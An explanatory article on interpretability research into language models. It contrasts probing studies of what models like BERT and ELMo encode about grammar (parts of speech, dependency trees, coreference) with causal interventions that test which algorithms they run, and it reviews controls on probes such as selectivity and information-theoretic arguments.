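# What language models encode about grammar and which algorithms they run: two questions in interpretability research

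## What each question asks of a language model

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word comes next, or which word fits a gap, from the surrounding text. Training sets its millions or billions of weights, and nobody writes rules of grammar into them, yet the models produce largely grammatical text. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, have asked two questions about how they do it. The first is whether the vectors a model computes while making a prediction contain linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The second is which sequence of internal steps leads from the text to the prediction. Evidence on the first question can look like evidence on the second, and researchers have argued for years about how far answers to the first support answers to the second.

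### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads work in parallel and move information from other token positions to the current one. Its feed-forward part, often called the MLP, consists of units known as neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision that a layer makes as a plain sum:

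h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the attention heads add, and f(i, l) is what the neurons add. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. So a hidden state can hold much information that a given later component never reads.

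After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. GPT-type models predict the next token, and their heads use only the current and earlier positions. BERT, which dominated research on language around 2019, learned by filling in masked tokens and uses the text on both sides of the gap.

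### The grammar in question

Much of the research concerns a few concepts from linguistics. A part of speech is a word class such as noun, verb or preposition. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "keys" is the subject and the phrase "to the cabinet" depends on "keys". Coreference means that expressions refer to the same thing, as "Maria" and "she" may in "Maria says she is late". Number agreement is the rule that an English verb takes a singular or plural form to match its subject.

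The phrase "The keys to the cabinet are" is a useful test because the noun nearest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular, while the subject, "keys", is plural. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "is" instead of "are".

### Two answers about one sentence

The encoding question is whether a specified kind of probe can use the model's hidden states at some layer and position to recover a property that linguists assign to the sentence. A probe is a small classifier or linear map that researchers train for this purpose while keeping the model fixed. In the running example, a positive answer means that some vector in the model encodes that the subject is plural.

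An answer to the algorithm question is an ordered set of steps, defined over internal variables, that turns the input into the output. One candidate answer has three steps. First, the model represents the subject's number at "keys". Second, it carries that number to the position from which it predicts the verb, which in a GPT-type model is the last token of the prompt, here "cabinet". Third, it raises the logit of the matching verb form, "are", above that of "is".

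Explaining which algorithm a model runs depends on knowing what it encodes, since a model cannot pass information about grammatical number from one place to another unless something in it represents number. But researchers can establish that a vector encodes "plural subject" without knowing where that information came from or whether the model uses it afterwards.

### Encoded, used, implemented

A third claim, that the model uses the property to make its prediction, falls between the two answers. An invented network, small enough to check by hand, illustrates how the three claims differ.

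Networks A and B each complete prompts of the form "The key(s) to the cabinet(s)" with "is" or "are". At the verb position, each network has a hidden state of two numbers, (s, c), where s is +1 if "key" is plural and −1 if it is singular, and c is defined the same way for "cabinet". Each network computes a score from this state and outputs "are" if the score is greater than zero and "is" otherwise. The score equals c in Network A and s in Network B.

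| Prompt | Hidden state (s, c) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| The key to the cabinets | (−1, +1) | are | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | (+1, −1) | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | (+1, +1) | are | are |

A probe that reads the first number in the hidden state recovers the subject's grammatical number without error in both networks, because their hidden states are identical. Network A encodes the subject's number but does not use it, since changing s from +1 to −1 leaves the score at c. A careless tester could miss this, because Network A still chooses the right verb on the first and last prompts, where the two nouns have the same grammatical number.

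Network B does use the property, since reversing s reverses the verb's number. Its algorithm is still unknown, because the description doesn't explain how s got its value. An earlier layer might find the noun that heads the phrase, wherever it is in the sentence, or it might copy the number of the first noun. Both algorithms would produce the same hidden states for all four prompts, and reversing s would have the same effect in both. They would give different results on "Beside the cabinet the keys", where the first noun is singular and the subject is plural. Even if we knew how the network picks the noun, the number could reach the verb position directly or through an intermediate token.

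The same caution applies to work on real models. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, quote a warning by Ian Tenney and colleagues that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Tenney and colleagues also warn that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not show that the pattern is absent. Rogers and colleagues contrast the evidence for syntax in BERT's vectors with an experiment by Allyson Ettinger, in which BERT's predictions stayed the same even with shuffled word order, truncated sentences, and missing subjects and objects. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax was incomplete or its tasks did not require that knowledge. They thought the latter more likely, since additional training on parsing had made little difference to BERT's performance on other tasks. This is indirect evidence about use, because it compares scores on whole tasks without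 changing the hidden states.

### Interventions

A more direct test is to change a value inside the model during a run and observe the output. Researchers call this an intervention. Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure as three runs, and they illustrate it with a singular "key" and a plural "keys" in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For the running example:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores its internal values.
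2. The researcher runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and stores those values as well.
3. The researcher repeats the first run, but overwrites the value of one component with its value from the second.

If the preference for "are" shrinks or turns into a preference for "is", the choice depends on something the component carries. An intervention that takes its replacement value from another input is called an interchange intervention. Because the two prompts differ only in the number of the subject, whatever the swap transfers has to do with that noun's number or its form. A swap between unrelated sentences would transfer many things at once.

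The swap can also go the other way, placing a value from the plural run into the singular run. This tests whether one component is enough to restore the preference for "are", at least partly, whereas the first direction tests whether the model needs that component. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each carry the number and either alone is enough, overwriting one in the plural run changes nothing, but copying one's plural value into the singular run restores the preference for "are".

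Ablation is a cruder method that replaces a component's value with zero or with an average over many inputs. Rai and colleagues caution that the replacement may be unlike any value that occurred in training, so a change in output may reflect the unusual value and not the loss of the component. In Network B, for example, s averages 0 over the four prompts, but none of them produces that value. With s set to 0, the network always answers "is" because 0 is not greater than 0, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it treats the singular as its default.

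Rai and colleagues generally recommend measuring the effect with the difference between two logits, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change this difference, though it would change the probability of "are".

A single successful swap supports the claim that the model uses number, but testing the three-step algorithm requires swaps at different layers and positions. If the number moves from "keys" to the verb position somewhere in the middle layers, swapping the hidden state at "keys" should change the verb when done in the early layers but not in the late ones. Swapping the hidden state at "cabinet" should change the verb only in the late layers. If a late swap at "keys" still changes the verb, the proposed algorithm is wrong about the timing or the route, even though number affects the output.

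### Levels of description

Cognitive scientists faced a similar problem with the brain long before, and many adopted a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. At the level of computational theory, one describes which transformation from inputs to outputs the system is meant to achieve. For agreement, this is the mapping from the beginning of a sentence to the verb form that matches its subject. At the level of representations and algorithms, one describes how the system represents the inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. At the level of implementation, one describes how the physical medium or software carries this out, which in a transformer means particular heads, neurons and weights.

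Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, use the middle level to sort interpretability research into two kinds. Semantic interpretation is the study of which latent properties a network represents and how these contribute to its behaviour. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of which operations the network performs over its representations and which algorithm these operations form. "Semantic" here does not mean "as opposed to grammatical", so a study of parts of speech or syntax trees counts as semantic interpretation. This category covers both the properties a network encodes and those it uses, so the warning that a probe measures only what one can predict from a vector still applies. Davies and Khakzar treat this gap between prediction and use as perhaps the most important concern about probing.

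They insist on the division, even though both halves sit at the same level, because the common definition of the field as reverse engineering clearly covers the search for circuits but leaves it unclear whether the study of representations belongs. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Naming those components describes the implementation. To describe an algorithm, the researcher must also say what each component computes.

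Davies and Khakzar call the two aims related but distinct and ask whether one framework could serve both. They discuss causal abstraction, an approach by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, as a candidate. A researcher draws a causal diagram with representations as nodes and operations as links, then uses interchange interventions to test whether the network behaves as the diagram predicts. Davies and Khakzar judged that, as of 2024, such studies had either examined toy models and tasks or intervened in only one layer of a larger network, and had not yet shown how a full-sized model transforms its representations from layer to layer.

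### How the two lines of research began

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models back to 2016. The early analyses mainly concerned recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The BlackboxNLP workshop followed in 2018, and in 2020 the main conference in computational linguistics opened a track for interpretability. By then BERT had become the most popular model to study, and research into how it and similar transformers work internally was called "BERTology". The survey by Rogers and colleagues already covered more than 150 studies of BERT. Many of these addressed the encoding question. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), for instance, starts with a set of linguistic features and examines how well BERT captures them. The methods included probes, fill-in-the-gap tests and the analysis of attention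 patterns.

The algorithm question became prominent separately, through research on computer vision. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, which opened the Circuits series on the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They traced how simpler line and curve detectors combine into neurons that respond to curves, and treated how such a neuron is built and how later neurons use it as separate pieces of evidence. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. In 2021, after members of the group had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues turned to language models, aiming to recover a transformer's computations much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They began with attention-only models of at most two layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe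 argue that the approach was new in computer vision but continued existing work in language, and that the two communities long published in different places and often missed each other's work. They count four current uses of "mechanistic", from a strict demand for causal explanation to a label for interpretability research in general, so a study called mechanistic may address either question.

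## Reading parts of speech, syntax trees and coreference out of hidden states

Researchers usually answer the encoding question by training a probe. The best-known probing studies date from 2017 to 2019, and many are about BERT and ELMo. ELMo is a recurrent language model from 2018 that processes a sentence in both directions.

### How a probing experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT encodes parts of speech. "Rust" is a good word to test, because it is a noun in "The rust spread" and a verb in "The keys to the cabinet rust". The experiment has five steps:

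1. The researcher freezes the model's weights, so that nothing in the experiment can teach the model grammar.
2. The researcher runs the model on sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, and stores each word's hidden state at each layer. If the model cuts a word into several tokens, averaging their vectors gives one vector for the word.
3. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state at one layer. A linear classifier multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a constant for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Hidden states in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, consist of 768 numbers, so a linear probe for 17 parts of speech has 17 × 768 + 17 = 13,073 weights of its own.
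4. The researcher tests the classifier on labelled sentences that it did not meet in training.
5. The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for the other layers and compares the scores.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. "Rust" has the same starting vector whichever words surround it, so a probe on the starting vectors can learn which label each word usually has, but it cannot tell the noun "rust" from the verb. For parts of speech, the usual label is often correct. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found that a probe on the starting vectors got 89% of the tags right in one evaluation set. The improvement over this baseline is the interesting number, because only the later layers can bring in information from the rest of the sentence.

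Even a large improvement may come partly from the probe, which might have learned the task largely by itself from the labelled examples. Researchers test for this with control experiments.

Early studies probed a single vector for a whole sentence. Yossi Adi and colleagues (2017) tested whether such vectors contained the sentence's length, its words and their order, and Alexis Conneau and colleagues (2018) added syntactic properties such as tense and the depth of the syntax tree. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *What do you learn from context?* that a sentence vector pools information from every word, so a successful probe does not show where in the sentence the information was. They probed the vectors of individual words and phrases instead.

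### Edge probing

Their method, edge probing, puts many kinds of linguistic annotation into one format. Each example consists of one or two spans of text and a label. For parts of speech, the span is a single word. For dependencies, the spans are a word and the word it depends on, and the label is the relation between them. In "Atmosphere is always fun", for instance, "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun". For coreference, the spans are two expressions, and the label is true if they refer to the same thing and false otherwise.

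The other tasks concern phrase types, named entities, semantic roles, proto-roles and relations. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", for example, Mary is the pusher. Proto-roles are finer properties, such as whether the pusher is aware of pushing. The relation task is to identify how two things are connected, for example as cause and effect.

The probe combines the hidden states inside each span into one vector and passes the result through a small two-layer network. It receives nothing from outside the spans, so if it labels "Atmosphere" and "fun" correctly, any information it used from the rest of the sentence was already in the vectors for those two words.

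The table gives results for BERT-large, which has 24 layers. The scores are F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The second column shows scores for probes that read only the starting vectors, and the third shows scores for probes that read a weighted mix of all layers.

| Task | Starting vectors | All layers | Gain |
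|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Phrase types | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Proto-roles (first of two datasets) | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

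Context helps greatly with phrase types and dependencies, and less with proto-roles. The hard pronouns appear in sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where only the meaning shows who "they" are. BERT-large's score on them is low and uncertain by about six points in either direction. From results like these, Tenney and colleagues concluded that the models they tested encoded syntax better than higher-level meaning. The relation task is an apparent exception, but many of its examples contain a giveaway word such as "caused". Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to ELMo's baseline produced more than 70% of the full model's improvement over that baseline.

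Two further baselines, also for ELMo, help explain the gains on syntax. The first replaced all the weights above the starting vectors with random ones. Even this untrained network beat the starting vectors, because it still mixed information between neighbouring words, but the trained weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement. The second also gave the probe the starting vectors of the two words on either side. Averaged over the tasks, this closed 79% of the gap between the starting vectors and the full model, so the probe could have extracted much of its information from the immediate neighbours.

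Neighbouring words could not explain all of the full ELMo model's performance. Its score was only 7 points lower for dependencies between words separated by eight others than for those between adjacent words. The scores for the random network and the neighbouring-word baselines fell rapidly with distance.

The probe that scores 95.4 on dependencies receives the correct pairs of words and only has to name the relation between them. It does not have to find the pairs, so the score does not mean that BERT's hidden states contain a complete parse.

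### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

Before models like BERT, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged the parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference, each using the output of earlier programs. In their pipeline study, Tenney and colleagues used edge probing to test whether these properties appear in the same order in BERT's layers. They assigned a layer to each task in two ways.

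The first way uses one probe with access to all the layers. Along with the classifier, training learns a weight s(ℓ) for each layer ℓ, and the weights sum to 1. The probe's input for token i is a scaled average of its hidden states:

h(i) = γ · Σ s(ℓ) h(i, ℓ)

Here γ is a learned scaling factor. The task's "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under these weights, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ).

The second way uses a series of probes, in which probe ℓ has access to layers 0 to ℓ. The gain from adding a layer is Δ(ℓ) = F1(ℓ) − F1(ℓ − 1), and the "expected layer" weights each layer by its gain:

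expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1 upwards

Starting at layer 1 leaves out the examples that the starting vectors already solve.

By both measures, parts of speech came earliest in BERT-large, followed by phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base, which has 12 layers. For many tasks, though, the largest gains in F1 came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to the many examples that are easy to guess from superficial statistics. For relations and proto-roles, the learned weights were almost uniform, so those tasks had no clear location in the network.

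Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In a poster, Tenney and colleagues trace "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" through BERT-base. From layer 2 or 3 onward, the probes labelled "toronto" as the thing being smoked, but its entity label changed from a place to an organisation (the sports team) only over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role came before the entity type it helped to determine, the reverse of the traditional order.

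Reducing a task to an average layer can also mislead. Suppose two tasks each gain 10 points of F1 over the starting vectors, and in both, easy examples become solvable at layer 1 and hard ones at layer 10. If the first task gains 8 points from easy examples and 2 from hard ones, its expected layer is (8 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 2.8. If the second gains 4 from easy examples and 6 from hard ones, its expected layer is 6.4. The second task then seems to be solved much higher in the network, although the two differ only in their mix of examples.

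In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence for the claimed separation by layer and found it inconclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds. With it they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. They still thought BERT's structure had a linguistic basis, but not one that layers alone could explain.

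The word "pipeline" also suggests an algorithm in which later layers build on the results of earlier ones. An order among probe scores is equally compatible with such an algorithm and with later layers that compute coreference without using any of the syntax encoded in earlier ones. The original study did not intervene on the hidden states, so it could not distinguish between these possibilities.

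### The structural probe

In edge probing, a classifier is given pairs of words and predicts their labels. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether the hidden states of a sentence contain its whole dependency tree.

They began by describing a tree in terms of distances. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Under Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, "The keys to the cabinet rust" has five links. "Keys" depends on "rust", the first "the" and "cabinet" depend on "keys", and "to" and the second "the" depend on "cabinet". In the sentence, "rust" is next to "cabinet" and four positions from "keys", but in the tree it is one link from "keys" and, through "keys", two links from "cabinet". The distances between all pairs of words determine the links, since two words are linked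 exactly when their distance is 1.

Vectors have distances too, but a hidden state carries much besides syntax, so the distance between two whole vectors need not match the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a matrix B that picks out the part of the space where it does. The squared distance after applying B is

d(i, j)² = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. They trained B to minimise the difference between this quantity and the tree distance T(i, j), over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

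minimise Σ (1/n²) Σ |T(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

The inner sum runs over the word pairs in a sentence of n words, and the outer sum runs over sentences. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating the total. Training changes only B, which is the same for every sentence.

For example, suppose that hidden states consist of three numbers, with "rust" at (0, 0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0, 3) and "cabinet" at (1, 1, 1), and that B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

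| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys, rust | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| keys, cabinet | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| cabinet, rust | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Before the transformation, the closest pair is "cabinet" and "rust", as in the string. Afterwards, the distances match the tree exactly.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice, and the example sentence suggests why. "Keys" has three neighbours in the tree: the first "the", "cabinet" and "rust". Each is one step from "keys" and two steps from the other two. With ordinary distances, every pair of neighbours would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "keys", which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, each link can point at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two neighbours is then 1 + 1 = 2.

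Distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find this direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length ‖B h(i)‖² approximates a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. In the small example, the same B happens to give both the distances and the depths, with squared lengths of 0 for "rust", 1 for "keys" and 2 for "cabinet".

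The researchers turned predicted distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They scored it with the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of links in the correct tree that the predicted tree also contains. The score ignores each link's direction and name, and the researchers left out punctuation. For "The keys to the cabinet rust", joining each word to the next would produce five links, of which two are correct ("The" with "keys", and the second "the" with "cabinet"), for a UUAS of 40%.

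The tests used Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-parsed English. The trees followed Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme in which a preposition counts as a separate step. Under that scheme, "cabinet" depends on "to" and is three steps from "rust", so the correct distance depends partly on convention.

| Vectors or baseline | UUAS (%) | Correlation with tree distances | Root identified (%) |
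|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo starting vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of starting vectors, nearer words weighted more | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Starting vectors plus an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

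The correlation compares the rank order of predicted and true distances. The last column comes from the depth probe. The low score for the starting vectors indicates that the probe cannot build trees from word identity alone. The untrained layer is a more demanding comparison because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about language. BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the untrained layer were mostly simple variations on linking each word to the next.

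The part of the space that encodes the tree is also small. Hidden states in BERT-large have 1,024 dimensions, but accuracy stopped improving once the transformed space had 64 or 128.

Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly parse more accurately. They chose a linear map because it tests a much more specific hypothesis, that the distances between all pairs of words are a geometric property of the representation space. Their result does not show that BERT's later layers compute those distances.

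John Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* connects the method to subject–verb agreement. If the subject is closer to the verb in the syntax tree than any attractor is, a model could in principle use that distance to choose the right noun. Hewitt applied the probe to four sentences with a singular subject and a growing number of plural attractors. The predicted trees contained errors that a parser would not make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject stayed close to the verb. This remained largely true when he made the sentence ungrammatical by changing the verb to plural, which suggests that the probe was not merely matching words with the same number. But BERT had the verb in its input, so these sentences did not test how a model chooses the verb.

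### Attention heads that match grammatical relations

Researchers look for syntax in attention weights as well as in hidden states. When an attention head updates a token's vector, it assigns every available token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base.

"What Does BERT Look At?" treated each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. The head's prediction for a given word was the other word to which it gave the most attention weight. The paper compared these predictions with the dependencies in the Penn Treebank, both from dependent to governing word and the reverse. The baseline always chose a word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right, using the distance that worked best for each relation.

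| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "keys" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "lost" and "keys" in "She lost the keys" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | "her" and "keys" | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | "to" and "cabinet" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | "keys" and "rust" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | "cabinet" and "keys" in "cabinet keys" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
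| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

A few attention heads closely match a particular relation, but no single head covers all of syntax. For the subject relation, which matters most for agreement, the best head is only 13 points above the baseline. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head barely beats the baseline.

One head also matched coreference links. It gave the most weight to a correct earlier expression for 65% of the expressions that refer back to something. Picking the nearest candidate was right 27% of the time, and picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time. A simple set of rules that also checked number, gender and person did better than the head, at 69%.

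Since different heads match different relations, Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on the attention weights from all the heads to estimate which word governed each word. A weighted combination of the heads found the right word 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77% when the probe could use separate pretrained word vectors to adjust each head's weight for the two words involved. The same design reached only 30% on a BERT with mostly random parameters, and a small network given the word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58%. The 77% score counts the direction of each relation, so it isn't directly comparable with the structural probe's UUAS, which ignores direction.

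Attention heads move information, but their weights show only which positions a head draws on, not what it copies from there or whether a later component uses it. Finding a head that links verbs with their objects therefore does not establish that the head is a step in an algorithm. Clark and colleagues noted research in which large changes to attention weights often left predictions unchanged, and other work in which many heads could be removed with little loss of performance. They considered a head's match with a grammatical relation a finding about what BERT had learned, even if the model did not always use that head in a particular task.

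### What researchers concluded, and how much text they covered

These results mattered in a dispute over whether language models learn anything like grammar or only which words tend to occur together. BERT and ELMo were trained without syntax trees. Hewitt and Manning took their results as evidence that the geometry of the vectors implicitly contains entire trees. Tenney and colleagues thought their probes supported the view that deep language models can represent the kinds of abstractions linguists have traditionally thought necessary for processing language. Clark and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict words is enough to make it sensitive to hierarchical structure.

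These conclusions are best supported where the probes beat untrained networks and simple rules about word position. There is less evidence that the models process sentences as a linguist would, and later comparisons found that probe scores did not always predict a model's grammatical behaviour.

In *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) review 160 papers on syntax, morphology, word meaning and discourse in many languages, from a literature search that ran to October 2024. They credit research such as Hewitt and Manning's with starting efforts to find linguistic knowledge inside transformers. They say the subject is still controversial because some researchers continue to attribute the models' success to statistical correlations between words.

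Probing can cover many kinds of grammatical structure because it needs only labelled text. An experiment on "is" and "are" requires prompts that lead up to a verb and a behaviour to score. A structural probe applies to every pair of words in a newspaper sentence, even a long sentence with several clauses that no existing test covers. Edge probing can compare parts of speech, semantic roles and coreference in the same model with the same type of classifier. Researchers can then break down the scores by relation or by distance, as Tenney and colleagues did when they found that ELMo's vectors still carried information about dependencies across eight intervening words. Probing is limited to the text that has been annotated, which in these 2019 studies was English, mostly from newspapers and the web.

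## Control experiments on probes

Researchers may train a probe on almost a million labelled words, which is enough for the probe itself to learn a lot of grammar. A high score could also come from the meanings of the words, the usual shape of English sentences or the way linguists chose to draw syntax trees. From 2019, researchers designed experiments to separate these sources from what the hidden states contain, though they disagreed about what "contain" should mean.

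### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well a probe does when there is no grammar to find. They gave each word a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Rust" might be tagged as a preposition, for example, whether it was used as a noun or a verb. A language model could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from its hidden state and recalling its tag from the probe's training data.

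Hewitt and Liang called this a control task. They trained the same kinds of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and defined a probe's selectivity as the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results for ELMo's first layer above the starting vectors, using the Penn Treebank and its 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
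|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones. It has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe, so it has far more room to store a list of words and their tags. Its tiny advantage on the real tags may therefore come from this extra capacity and not from ELMo. Shrinking the multilayer probe's hidden layer to 10 units removed 12 points of accuracy on the random tags and almost none on the real ones.

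Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for predicting which word governs each word in the dependency tree. They randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real trees and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, was more selective, at 6.6, but less accurate on the real trees, at 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang inferred that a bilinear function cannot extract some of what ELMo encodes about trees.

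Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and guess its usual tag.

Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise labels, but it may not have done so on the real task, where there are regularities to exploit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) also objected, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that giving each word a single random tag removes all ambiguity, so the ideal solution is a look-up table with no learned weights. They considered memorising words part of knowing a language and saw no reason to penalise it.

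*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can hold no information about random labels. That assumption is doubtful because each label depends only on the word, and hidden states usually identify the word.

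Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to part-of-speech probes, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probing. Researchers have also applied selectivity to distributed alignment search, a method that learns where in a hidden state to intervene.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control by an average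 of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### The information-theoretic argument

Pimentel and colleagues also had a more basic objection. Their argument has three premises:

1. The amount of information that a hidden state holds about a property is the mutual information between the two. If T is the property and R the hidden state, this is I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.
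2. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and no computation on a sentence can add information about its parse. This is an instance of a theorem called the data-processing inequality.
3. No two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states. In principle, then, one can work back from the hidden states to the sentence, so the computation has lost nothing either.

BERT's hidden states for a sentence therefore hold exactly as much information about its parse as the sentence itself does. The same is true of any network that satisfies the third premise, and an untrained network can satisfy it.

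Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe reveals structure in the representation or has just learned the task. Under this definition of information, there is no difference between the two. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower error gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

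One study estimated how much information multilingual BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. FastText left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque, it left more uncertainty than fastText (0.36 bits against 0.29). This should be impossible, because BERT's hidden state also identifies the word, but the probes were imperfect and had limited training data.

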